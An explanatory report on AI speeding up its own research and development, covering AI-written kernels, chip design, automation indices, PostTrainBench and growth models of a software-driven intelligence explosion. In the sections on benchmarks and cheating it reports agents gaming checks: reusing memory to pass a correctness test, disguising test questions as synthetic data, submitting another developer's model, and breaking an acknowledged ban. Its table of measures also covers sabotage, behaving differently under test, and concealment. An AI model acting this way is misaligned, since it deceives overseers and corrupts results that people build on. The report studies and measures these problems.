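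Software creates a similar bias, and Nvidia's experiments with AI-written kernels suggest how large it can be. In *AVO*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent to improve kernels for the B200. On standard attention, which experts had already tuned for months, the agent gained at most 10.5% over a leading public kernel. On GatedDeltaNet, a less common design whose computation grows more slowly with text length, it gained up to 4.1×. A researcher who compared the two designs' running times before this work could have rejected GatedDeltaNet partly because its software was poor.

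Hooker's argument does not show that a better alternative to the transformer exists. The transformer may have won partly on merit, since it also beats LSTMs per FLOP. But an alternative that needs specialised circuits to outperform the transformer faces a long delay, because companies want evidence before they design a chip, and researchers need the chip to produce that evidence at scale. AI can shorten the software part of this delay more easily than the hardware part.

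### What FlashAttention does

FlashAttention is a kernel for the transformer's attention operation. Attention compares each token with the others to produce a table of scores, converts the scores into weights using exponentials (a step called softmax), and uses the weights to combine information from the tokens.

A simple program writes the whole table to the chip's main memory. For 32,768 tokens, one table has about 1.07 billion entries, or 2.1 gigabytes at 16 bits each. The program writes the scores, reads them to calculate the weights, writes the weights and then reads those, which moves 8.6 gigabytes in total. On an H100 that takes at least 2.5 milliseconds. With lists of 128 numbers per token, the matrix arithmetic would take about 0.55 milliseconds at peak speed, so the chip's arithmetic units are idle most of the time.

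FlashAttention divides the table into tiles small enough for the fast memory inside the chip:

1. Load a block of tokens and calculate their scores.
2. Keep the largest score so far for each row, and subtract it before taking exponentials so that the numbers don't become too large.
3. Add the results to a running total. If a later block contains a larger score, rescale the earlier total to match.
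4. After the last block, divide by the sum of the weights.

The kernel gives the same result as the simple program, apart from rounding, because it changes only the order of the work. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) reports that the original 2022 version was two to three times as fast as the standard implementation.

### Why engineers rewrite it for new chips

The best order for a program's operations depends on how fast each part of the chip is. FlashAttention-2 split the work more evenly among a chip's processing units, but it reached only 35% utilisation on the H100. *FlashAttention-3* (Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues, 2024) raised this to 75% by using the H100's ability to move data and multiply matrices at the same time, and by calculating exponentials for one block while multiplying another. It was 1.5 to 2 times as fast as FlashAttention-2 on the same chip. It appeared about two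 years after the H100, so for much of that time buyers got less from the chip than it could deliver.

The B200 changed the balance again by speeding up matrix multiplication but not exponentials. Suppose an attention calculation on an H100 needs 60 microseconds for matrix multiplication and 40 for exponentials. If the two overlap perfectly, the total is 60 microseconds. On a B200, the multiplication takes about 27 microseconds but the exponentials still take 40, so the total is 40. Attention therefore runs only 1.5 times as fast, even though the chip multiplies matrices 2.25 times as fast.

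In *FlashAttention-4*, Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues (2026) redesigned the kernel for this balance. The new kernel calculates some exponentials with polynomials to avoid the overloaded circuits, skips rescaling steps that would make little difference, and uses the B200's new on-chip memory for intermediate results. Even chips of the same generation can need different kernels. *MpFA* (2026) explains that kernels written for the consumer version of Nvidia's Blackwell design can't fully use the data-centre version, which handles matrix multiplication differently.

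Tuning continued after FlashAttention-4. In *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling*, Stashuk, Yu and Shah (2026) describe a kernel that was 7.3% faster than FlashAttention-4 on average across 24 cases on the B200, mainly because they removed rescaling from the repeated part of the work. Their kernel was 13% faster in one group of cases and 1.5% slower in another.

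### How quickly AI can write kernels

AI agents are well suited to writing kernels because a computer can check whether a kernel's output is correct and measure how long the kernel takes to run. Chen and colleagues gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 the manuals for the B200, the source code of FlashAttention-4 and a program that scored each attempt. Over seven days the agent tried more than 500 ideas and saved 40 successive versions. The final kernel was up to 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4 and up to 3.5% faster than Nvidia's own kernel, both of which had taken months of manual work. The agent then adapted it to another form of attention in about 30 minutes.

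Comparing the agent's seven days with the human engineers' several months is unfair to the engineers, because the agent started from their code. For shorter texts in which each token could attend to every other one, the agent's advantage was within measurement noise. The fastest result, 1,668 trillion operations a second, is about 74% of the B200's peak, so further tuning could make that case at most 1.35 times as fast.

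Gains on one kernel also have a limited effect on the whole system. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov et al., Google DeepMind, 2025) describes an agent that repeatedly edits programs, tests them and builds on the best ones. The agent made a matrix-multiplication kernel used to train Google's Gemini models 23% faster on average, which cut total training time by 1%. If the whole saving came from that kernel, it had taken up about 5% of the training time (0.01 ÷ (1 − 1/1.23)). The agent also sped up an implementation of FlashAttention by about 32% for one model configuration. Google may have gained more from the engineering time saved, since the search took days and such tuning usually takes months.

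OpenAI reports similar progress on Jalapeño. Each new model family still needs its own kernels, but with AI help OpenAI's engineers brought three open models to high performance within two months. For some parts of one model, AI-written kernels ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as kernels written by human experts. OpenAI chose which parts to report and does not give the speedup for the whole model. If those parts took half of the running time, a 1.8× speedup would make the whole model about 1.29 times as fast.

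Benchmarks for this work are easy to misread. *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gives a model 250 tasks written in PyTorch, a standard programming library, and counts how often the model produces a kernel that is correct and faster than PyTorch's version. In early 2025 the best models managed this in under 20% of cases, but that result is poor evidence about current models. PyTorch's version is easier to beat than a kernel that experts have tuned for one chip, so a large speedup on the benchmark may have little commercial value.

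A faulty checker can make a score meaningless. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced that its agent had produced kernels 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch's. Outsiders found that some kernels skipped the required calculation. The agent had exploited a flaw in the testing program, passing the correctness check by reusing memory that already held the answers. Sakana acknowledged the error.

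Even for correct kernels, the measured speedup depends on the test. On the original timing program for FlashAttention-4, the results of Stashuk and colleagues work out to average gains of about 5% in the forward pass, which produces the output, and 9% in the backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the parameters. On another benchmark, TritonBench, the gains were 13% and 24%. The two tests may cover different cases, so a forecaster should use the one closest to the real workload.

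### How far AI shortens chip design

AI has already improved circuits in commercial chips. OpenAI estimates that changes proposed by its models, starting with o3-mini in early 2025, reduced the area of Jalapeño's basic circuits by about 13% in the vector unit and 10% in the matrix unit. Shan and colleagues had earlier reported 8% for the vector unit. If the matrix unit's circuits take up 10% less area, designers can fit about 11% more of them in the same space. The chip as a whole would gain less, because memory links and networks also take up area.

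OpenAI also claims gains of up to 14% in speed, power or area on parts of AMD's leading graphics processors, and calls this about a year of progress in under five months. If that is right, AI made this work at least 2.4 times as fast. AMD has included some of the changes in a design it has sent for manufacture. But 14% was the best result, and OpenAI has not published enough detail for outsiders to check its estimate of a year.

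OpenAI's public test is a less convincing measure of industrial skill. Models must either speed up two small open-source processors or design them from written requirements. The models scored higher when they designed from scratch, possibly because they could leave out features that the workloads didn't need. A design could also use up to 16 times the original area without failing, and the test estimated clock speed without a physical layout.

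AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in a future TPU, and Google's engineers confirmed that the circuit still worked. Standard design software found the same simplification later in the process, so the result shows that an AI agent can make a valid change to RTL, but not that the change improved the final chip.

AlphaChip, Google's system for physical layout, has been disputed for longer. Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues introduced it in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (2021). The system places large blocks, mostly memory, on a grid one at a time, and other software then places the smaller circuits. The resulting layout is scored on estimated wire length and crowding, and reinforcement learning makes better placements more likely. Google reported that, after training on earlier designs, AlphaChip produced layouts in under six hours that matched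 or beat those of human experts.

For *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), researchers at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the method. In their tests, it generally did worse than a commercial tool and simulated annealing, a much older method that tries random changes and gradually becomes stricter about which it keeps. Google's reply, *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024), objected that the San Diego team had not trained the system on earlier designs, had used far less compute and had stopped training too soon. It also argued that the test chips were too old to represent modern ones.

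The lack of pre-training is a serious objection, because learning from earlier designs was central to Google's method. But Google's strongest results come from private TPU designs, so outsiders cannot reproduce them. Google still uses AlphaChip, which suggests that its engineers find it helpful but doesn't show that it beats the best alternatives given the same computing time. A fair test would give each method the same unseen modern designs and compare the finished layouts.

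Goldie and Mirhoseini have since founded Ricursive Intelligence, which claims that AI can automate chip design from beginning to end, so that chips and AI models improve each other much faster. AlphaChip handles one step of physical layout, so it is little evidence for that claim. Stronger evidence would be a complete chip with published start, tape-out and deployment dates, and a comparison with a similar project that used ordinary tools.

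### Fabrication, memory and power

Faster design leaves much of the schedule unchanged. About 41 months separate mid-2024 from the end of 2027, when OpenAI expects most of Jalapeño's initial output. Only nine of those months fall between the first RTL and tape-out. Halving that stage would shorten the whole period by 11%, and removing it would shorten the period by 22%.

AI could save more time by catching errors before tape-out than by halving Jalapeño's RTL-to-tape-out stage, which would save 4.5 months. If fabrication and packaging take about six months, catching an error early could avoid a delay of about that length. The saving depends on how much of the chip the factory would have to remake. OpenAI ordered a revised Jalapeño after tape-out. Shan and colleagues expect the revision to do about 25% more work per watt.

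Even a chip design with no errors takes time to manufacture. Nvidia completed the tape-out of its Rubin chip and package in October 2025, and the first systems began reaching customers about ten months later. Writing RTL faster doesn't shorten the chemical and printing steps, and a company also needs a place in the factory's production schedule.

Memory comes from other factories with their own limits. Each Jalapeño chip needs 216 gibibytes of high-bandwidth memory. Broadcom's chief executive blames surging demand for memory for lower profit margins on custom chips, according to *OpenAI and Broadcom build a chip to rival Nvidia's Blackwell*, a Reuters report carried by TechCentral. A better design might need less memory for the same work, but new memory factories would still take a long time to build.

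Data centres also need power, and Shan and colleagues report that connecting to the electricity grid often takes longer than either chip production or construction. Some companies install gas turbines at the site to avoid the wait. CNA's *OpenAI eyes SB Energy data center for 'Jalapeno' AI chips* repeats a report by The Information that on 1 December 2026 OpenAI was still in talks over a site for about 300 megawatts of Jalapeño chips. Reuters could not verify the report, and OpenAI may have other sites ready. At 700 watts a chip, 300 megawatts would support at most about 430,000 chips, and fewer in practice because servers, networking and cooling also use power.

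HackerNoon's *OpenAI Partners With Broadcom to Build 10GW of Custom AI Chips* gives a much larger overall target of 10 gigawatts between the second half of 2026 and the end of 2029, or almost 3 gigawatts a year. When power is the limit, a more efficient chip increases output without a new grid connection. The revised Jalapeño's expected 25% gain would let a 300-megawatt site do as much work as a 375-megawatt site running the original version.

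## Measuring how much AI speeds up its own redesign

AI agents can tune a kernel in days and shrink parts of a chip, but a forecaster needs to know how much such help speeds up AI progress as a whole. Published figures usually measure something narrower. Four quantities are easy to confuse:

- the share of a company's code that AI writes
- the share of its research tasks that AI carries out
- the speed-up on a single task
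- the speed-up of AI progress as a whole

AI can write most of a company's code, many times faster than people do, while overall progress speeds up only a little.

### Why a large speed-up can have a small effect

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the effect of speeding up part of a job:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time that went into the part AI speeds up, and s is the speed-up on that part. If AI does half of the work 10 times as fast, the job takes 0.5 + 0.05, or 55% of its original time, which is an overall speed-up of 1.8×. If AI did its half instantly, the overall speed-up would be only 2×. Doubling the speed of 90% of the work also gives 1.8×, so a forecaster needs to know both p and s.

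The share of code that AI writes doesn't measure how much time it saves, because writing code is only part of a project. If writing code takes 30% of a project's time, and AI writes 80% of the code 10 times as fast as a person would, then AI speeds up 24% of the project. The overall speed-up is 1 / (0.76 + 0.024), or about 1.3×.

AI can also create work. The table shows an imaginary research project in which AI writes code 10 times as fast and halves the time for planning and analysis, but doubles the time people spend checking.

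| Activity | Days without AI | Days with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 30 | 3 |
| Waiting for experiments to run | 40 | 40 |
| Planning and analysis | 20 | 10 |
| Checking code and results | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 73 |

The project finishes 1.4 times as fast. The researcher's working time falls from 60 days to 33, so someone who starts other projects while experiments run could complete 1.8 times as many, given enough chips to run the extra experiments. Each project would still take 73 days, which matters when the next idea depends on the last result.

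The formula also assumes that people keep doing the same work, but in practice they do more of whatever has become easier. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the example of more than 800 fixes that Claude made in April 2026, which cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic presents them as work that would not otherwise have happened, so counting them as four years saved would exaggerate the speed-up.

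### Anthropic's figures for code

As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines of code that Anthropic merged to production, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic considers this figure conservative because its records omit some of Claude's work and because other software automatically generated some of the remaining lines. Its leaders have given a figure of 90% or more, which also includes scripts and experimental code.

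Other companies describe their use of AI more loosely. In their paper on an intelligence explosion, Chan and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying it uses AI in practically all parts of the company, and Google as saying it uses AI, to different degrees, in almost all work that involves writing code. These statements don't show how much of the work AI did.

Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote 85% of that code, the other 15% would be 1.2 times what the engineer merged a day in 2024. Claude's code would then mostly add to what people used to write rather than replace it. Anthropic says the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

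In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 members of its research teams how much more they produced with its Mythos Preview model than they would have without any AI. The median answer was about 4× for projects they would have worked on anyway. This figure is closer to what a forecaster needs, but it is based on people's opinions of their own output. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

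### The training-code task

Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model. The new model is asked to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3× in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52× in April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4×.

The 52× is how much faster the finished program runs, not how much faster Claude works than a person. To measure the speed-up on the task, Anthropic would have to compare how long Claude and a researcher take to reach the same result. The gain also depends on how inefficient the original program was. Anthropic warns against reading the 52× as a speed-up of real training, where engineers have already removed much of the waste.

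The rise from 3× to 52× is still good evidence that Claude improved at this kind of work, since the task stayed the same. But like kernel writing, this work is easy to check and suits AI unusually well.

### The share of research that Claude "leads"

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude carries out. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. As Raj explains in *AI is now building AI*, AI "collaborates" at AL3, doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. By August Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, and more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above.

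None of the work had reached AL5. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AL5 would require an AI system to identify a problem, decide what to do, and develop, test and deploy a solution, all without human involvement.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic built the index. The company collected about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 internal documents and messages and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 categories at its finest level. Claude then researched how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate copy of Claude rated the level of automation. Anthropic was therefore using Claude to assess Claude, and a consistent bias in the ratings would affect the whole index.

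The index can also rise quickly without much change in speed. Claude already collaborated on most tasks, so a moderate improvement could move many of them from AL3 to AL4 at about the same time. A task counts as led by Claude even if Claude takes as long as a person would.

Suppose, for illustration, that the shares of work are also shares of time. Suppose also that Claude does the 26% it leads 10 times as fast, makes the 65% it collaborates on 1.5 times as fast, and has no effect on the remaining 9%. The overall speed-up is then 1.8×. Doing the 26% instantly would raise it only to 1.9×, while making the collaborative work three times as fast would raise it to 3×. The overall speed-up therefore depends more on the work Claude shares with people than on the work it leads, and the index doesn't measure the speed of either.

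The staff survey supports this. Its median estimate of 4× dates from March, when Claude led about 1% of the work. Either close collaboration was already speeding up research a great deal, or staff were overestimating its effect.

### Choosing what to do next

Anthropic describes choosing problems and deciding which results to trust as the main remaining human advantage. To test Claude's judgement, it collected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful direction, showed models the work up to that point and asked them for the next step. A separate copy of Claude, given the outcome of the session, preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

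Anthropic had selected moments when the researcher's choice was poor. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If both kinds were equally common, the judge would prefer the model's suggestion about 42% of the time. The improvement from one model to the next is more informative than the comparison with people.

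In another experiment, Anthropic gave agents an open research problem on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Each method's score was the share of a performance gap that it closed. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The agents' method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

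OpenAI's experience is also a reason for caution. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 fails some of the company's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days, and Naam found slow progress in OpenAI's internal data on research tasks.

### PostTrainBench

Companies' figures are hard for outsiders to check, but anyone can run a public benchmark. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents can carry out post-training without human help. An agent receives a small pre-trained model (1.7 to 4 billion parameters), a target test, internet access and 10 hours on one H100. It has to find data, write the training program and submit an improved model. The benchmark uses four pre-trained models and seven tests, covering mathematics, science, programming, function calling, creative writing and health advice.

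The agents may not train on test questions, change the scoring program or submit a different model. A language model checks whether each run followed these rules, and a run that broke them receives the untrained model's score.

*TrainExplorer* (2026) gives more recent results on the same benchmark. The scores below are weighted averages across the seven tests.

| Model or agent | Score |
|---|---|
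| Untrained models | 7.5 |
| Untrained models shown a few worked examples | 18.1 |
| Agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.9 |
| Agent using Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 |
| Agent using Claude Opus 4.8 | 32.9 |
| Agent using GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.2 |
| GLM-5.2 in the Claude Code harness | 31.7 |
| GLM-5.2 in the TrainExplorer harness | 39.0 |
| Developers' own post-trained models | 51.1 |

The best score rose from 23.2 in March 2026 to 39.0 in November, which closed more than half of the gap to the developers' own models. The early part of the rise was probably the easiest, because untrained models often fail by answering in the wrong format. Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach about 30 just by teaching the models to follow instructions. The weaknesses are larger in creative writing, where TrainExplorer scored 34.7 and the developers' models scored 70.2, and in competition mathematics, where the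 scores were 11.4 and 29.2.

Agents beat the developers on some narrow targets. One trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, while Google's own version scored 67%. But the agent had to improve only one skill, whereas Google was building a general assistant. Developers also use thousands of GPU-hours for post-training, while the agents had 10 hours on one GPU. The benchmark doesn't include human engineers working on a single test within the same limits, so its scores can't be converted into a speed-up.

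The harness has a large effect here too. GLM-5.2 scored 7.3 points higher with TrainExplorer than with Claude Code. TrainExplorer has two main additions. The first is a library of more than 300 research papers, from which the agent starts by choosing possible methods. Ordinary agents tend to keep refining the first method they try. The second is a rule that the agent changes only one part of the training process at a time, so that it can see what caused each gain. On one of the small models, the score fell from 37.8 to 32.5 without the library and to 34.2 without the rule. People designed both additions, so part of the improvement comes from human research judgement built into the software.

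Developers have begun to train agents directly for this work. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes a system that generates practice tasks so that a model can learn to do post-training. Such training could make agents better at research in general, but it could also raise PostTrainBench scores without improving other kinds of research.

### Cheating on the benchmark

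The inspector found 23 suspected violations in a group of newly tested agents. Claude Opus 4.6, which had the highest score in March, accounted for 12 of them in 84 runs. It copied test questions into its training data and presented them as synthetic examples, and once renamed functions, which hid where they came from. Kimi K2.5, after repeated failures, submitted the developer's finished model as its own. GPT-5.1 Codex Max acknowledged a ban on using OpenAI's paid interface to create training data, but broke it several hours later. Rank and colleagues think the instruction had probably dropped out of the model's context.

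Cheating makes the scores harder to interpret. Any violation that the inspector misses can raise an agent's score. But an agent that is caught is given the untrained model's score, so a new model could score higher by cheating less, without being any better at training models. In a company's own research, undetected cheating would waste time, because staff might build on a false result.

### Fourteen proposed measures

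*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures that companies, governments and outside researchers could track. They cover the speed of research and whether people can still oversee it.

| Measure | How it can mislead |
|---|---|
| AI scores on research tests | Tests leave out vague goals and long projects, and their questions may leak into training data |
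| Trials comparing people, AI and mixed teams | Results depend on the tasks and on how skilled the people are |
| Tests of whether monitoring catches deliberate sabotage | They don't show whether AI would attempt sabotage unprompted |
| Tests for misaligned behaviour | Models may recognise a test and behave differently |
| Fall in the compute needed for a fixed score | It doesn't reveal the cause, or whether the best possible score has risen |
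| Staff estimates of AI's help | People misjudge the gain, and may stop counting automated tasks as part of their job |
| AI's role in high-stakes decisions | Staff may understate it, and the decisions may be poor |
| How researchers spend their time | Time is a poor guide to output, and priorities change for other reasons |
| Defects in AI-produced work | Existing checks may catch human errors more easily than AI errors |
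| Attempts by AI to subvert research | Successful concealment lowers the count |
| Number and performance of researchers | Hiring may rise because AI makes the remaining human work more valuable |
| Division of compute among activities | Better efficiency or customer demand can change the shares |
| Compute's share of research spending | It also rises with larger training runs or dearer chips |
| Actions AI may take without approval | Written rules may differ from practice |

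Chan and colleagues recommend combining the measures, since their weaknesses differ. If compute moved towards internal AI agents, researchers spent less time coding and the compute needed for a fixed score fell faster than before, these changes together would be stronger evidence of an AI-driven speed-up than any one alone. Companies would collect most of the data and might understate automation to avoid government intervention, so outside checks would be valuable.

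Even accurate measures of automation can give little warning of a sudden acceleration. Suppose AI does 90% of research 100 times as fast as people, who still do the last 10%. By Amdahl's law, research as a whole speeds up about 9×. If AI then takes over the last 10% at the same speed, the automated share rises by only 10 percentage points, but the overall speed-up jumps to 100×. Limits on compute would probably keep the actual gain smaller.

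### Looking for faster progress overall

The most direct test is whether AI progress has sped up since AI took over much of the coding. Anthropic notes that time horizons now double about every four months, down from seven. Yet its examples do not show further acceleration as Claude's share of the code grew. In March 2024, Claude 3 Opus could complete four-minute tasks. A year later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could complete tasks of about an hour and a half, and a year after that, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours. The horizon grew about 22-fold in the first year and eightfold in the second, when Claude went from writing a few percent of the code to writing much of it.

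Three models are too few to establish a slowdown. Much of the work on a model also happens months before its release, so the effect of better coding agents may appear only in later models. But these examples do not support the idea that a rising code share has already produced a large acceleration.

Software efficiency would be a better guide if researchers could measure it precisely. Chan and colleagues note that one threshold in Anthropic's safety policy is reached when two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace are compressed into one. If software had been improving 3× a year, doubling that pace would mean 9× a year. Anson Ho's 80% interval for recent software progress, 2× to 50× a year, contains both rates. Outsiders could easily miss an acceleration of this size, or mistake an error in their estimates for one.

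Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask companies to publish the growth of algorithmic efficiency inside their laboratories and the share of technical advances that AI produces. They also ask how research spending is divided among staff, data, experiments and running AI systems as researchers. Forecasters could use these figures to replace many of the assumptions in an Amdahl calculation with measurements.

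For now, Cunningham and colleagues rely on engineers' reported gains to estimate that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index has raised research productivity by about 9% since coding agents appeared. At that rate, a model ten points more capable would make research about 2.4 times as productive. The 9% is below the 15% per point that they calculate AI progress would need to keep accelerating without more people or chips. It is also too high if engineers overestimate how much AI helps them.

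## Estimating whether faster research can sustain itself

AI agents that speed up research also help produce better agents, which could speed it up further. Whether this loop keeps accelerating depends on how much harder each improvement makes it to find the next one. Forecasters study this with a growth model that economists developed for other technologies. They mainly want to know whether AI-made software improvements could keep accelerating AI progress while the stock of chips stays fixed, a scenario called a software-driven intelligence explosion.

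### The growth model and its threshold

In their paper on an intelligence explosion, Chan and colleagues write the model as

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is software efficiency, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, and E is research effort, counted in researchers or their AI equivalents. The exponent λ determines how much extra effort helps. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers only double the speed, because they duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β determines how quickly ideas become harder to find. The threshold follows in five steps:

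1. Divide both sides by A. The growth rate of efficiency is E^λ / A^β, so it falls as A rises unless effort also rises.
2. For the growth rate to stay constant, E^λ and A^β have to grow equally fast.
3. Efficiency then grows λ/β times as fast as effort. This ratio is the returns to research, r. If r is 2, efficiency doubles twice each time cumulative research effort doubles once.
4. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. Doubling the efficiency of running the AI lets those chips run twice as many AI researchers, so E is proportional to A.
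5. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β). It rises with A if λ is greater than β, which means that r is above 1.

The table compares three values of r, with β set to 1 and a first doubling of six months.

| | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to 32× efficiency | 40 months | 30 months | 23 months |
| Time to 1,024× efficiency | 121 months | 60 months | 35 months |
| Length of the next doubling | 24 months | 6 months | 1.5 months |

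With r at 1.2, the time between doublings shrinks so quickly that the formula reaches infinite efficiency after 46 months. Real progress would not get that far, because r has to fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits. The formula probably fails before then, since a doubling every six weeks is hard to achieve if each new model needs a three-month training run.

An r below 1 doesn't rule out a burst of fast progress. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day, and that a model uses about 500,000 tokens to do research work that would take a person up to a day. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million AI researchers, with a range of 2 million to 200 million. This assumes that AI as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's models, and that OpenAI would use all its inference capacity for research. If a workforce of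 that size appeared suddenly, research could speed up greatly at first, then slow down as ideas became harder to find.

### Published estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by dividing past growth in efficiency by past growth in research effort. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, measured effort by the number of human researchers in a field. For language models, they put the doubling time of efficiency at about eight months for training and about four months for running a model, then used six months for both.

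Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025) counted how many people had published papers in each of three fields of AI. The other estimates in Tadepalli's table come from Davidson and Houlden (2025) and from Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024).

| Estimate | Field | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
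| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | none given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most central estimates are above 1, but most ranges extend below it. In Ho and Whitfill's third field, the 90% interval runs from 0.38 to 2.71.

Counting authors is a rough way to measure research effort. A narrow definition of the field omits people in neighbouring fields whose work also helped, while a broad one includes people who contributed nothing. Either error changes the estimate of r only if the miscounted group grew at a different rate from the rest.

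The choice of research input can move r across the threshold. Tadepalli's central rate of efficiency growth is 0.92 a year on a continuous scale, or e^0.92 = 2.5×. Three measures of research input give very different results:

| Research input | Growth rate per year | r |
|---|---|---|
| Research and engineering staff across the sector | 0.21 | 4.4 |
| Staff at leading laboratories | 0.86 | 1.07 |
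| Staff and experimental compute, weighted by spending | 1.15 | 0.80 |

The third measure is the most complete for past progress because the number of chips grew each year along with the number of researchers. If the extra chips helped, dividing by staff alone credits researchers with some of the chips' contribution.

Anson Ho, and Chan and colleagues, also point out that rising training compute inflates r. The largest known software gains grow with compute, so part of the measured progress came from larger training runs and would stop if compute stopped growing. One of Tadepalli's four sources counts only gains that are the same at every scale and puts them at 0.09 a year. Dividing that by the 0.86 for laboratory staff gives an r of about 0.1.

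That figure is probably too low for a future with fixed compute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers found methods suited to large runs because companies kept building larger clusters. If companies could not expand their clusters, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that work better at the existing size, though nobody knows how many they would find.

### How fast the acceleration could be

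Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's results to estimate the speed of an explosion. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling of efficiency takes 76% as long as the one before. Starting from a doubling every 4.5 months, progress would become ten times as fast after about 17 months.

A λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high, since it means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Tadepalli and others assume that λ cannot exceed 1 because researchers duplicate work. Setting λ to 1 and keeping the same r lengthens the 17 months to about 23. The calculation also assumes that chips and data never limit research. But it starts from today's pace, so it leaves out any initial jump from adding millions of AI researchers.

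### The compute objection

People who doubt that software alone could cause an explosion argue that progress in machine learning depends on experiments. Researchers cannot work out from theory which ideas will improve a large model, so they have to test them, and the tests need chips. Better researchers can waste less computing time, but once the waste is gone, adding more such researchers would help little. Each new idea also takes more experiments to find than the last, so with a fixed number of chips, progress would eventually slow.

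Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, express the disagreement with a standard production function, which replaces E in the growth model:

F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

K is the compute available for research, L is the work of human and AI researchers, and γ is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is below 1, output has a limit that adding researchers cannot raise. The table shows research output relative to today's, with compute fixed and γ at 0.5.

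| σ | Output with 1,000 times the research labour | Ceiling with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0× | 2× |
| 0.7 | 4.5× | 5× |
| 0.83 | 10× | 32× |
| 0.91 | 18× | 1,024× |
| 1 | 32× | none |

An Epoch AI post used 0.7, an estimate for labour and capital in American manufacturing, and concluded that a software-driven explosion would end before efficiency improved tenfold.

The condition for an explosion depends on σ:

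- If σ is above 1, r has to exceed 1, as in the simple model.
- If σ is exactly 1, r × (1−γ) has to exceed 1. If compute has a weight of two thirds, about its estimated share of research spending, r has to exceed 3.
- If σ is below 1, β has to be negative, which means that ideas become easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, since a human workforce of constant size would then be enough to cause an explosion.

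### Two opposite results from the same data

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. A company that wants to do its research as cheaply as possible will use more compute per employee when wages rise relative to the price of compute. The size of the response reveals σ:

ln(K/L) = σ × ln(w/p) + constant

Here w is the wage and p is the price of a unit of compute. The result was 2.58, which means that when the price of compute halves, a company uses about six times as much compute per employee. Compute and researchers would then be close substitutes, and a shortage of chips would not prevent an explosion.

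In a second version, research depends on the number of experiments close in size to the largest models, calculated as research compute divided by the compute of a frontier training run. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers doesn't help unless the number of experiments also increases.

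The same facts can support both results. Suppose wages stay the same, the price of compute halves, and a company uses six times as much research compute per employee. The company appears to have responded strongly to the lower price. But if frontier training runs have also become six times as large, each employee can run only as many frontier-sized experiments as before. Each experiment now costs three times as much, and the company has not cut back on them, which suggests that it has no substitute for them.

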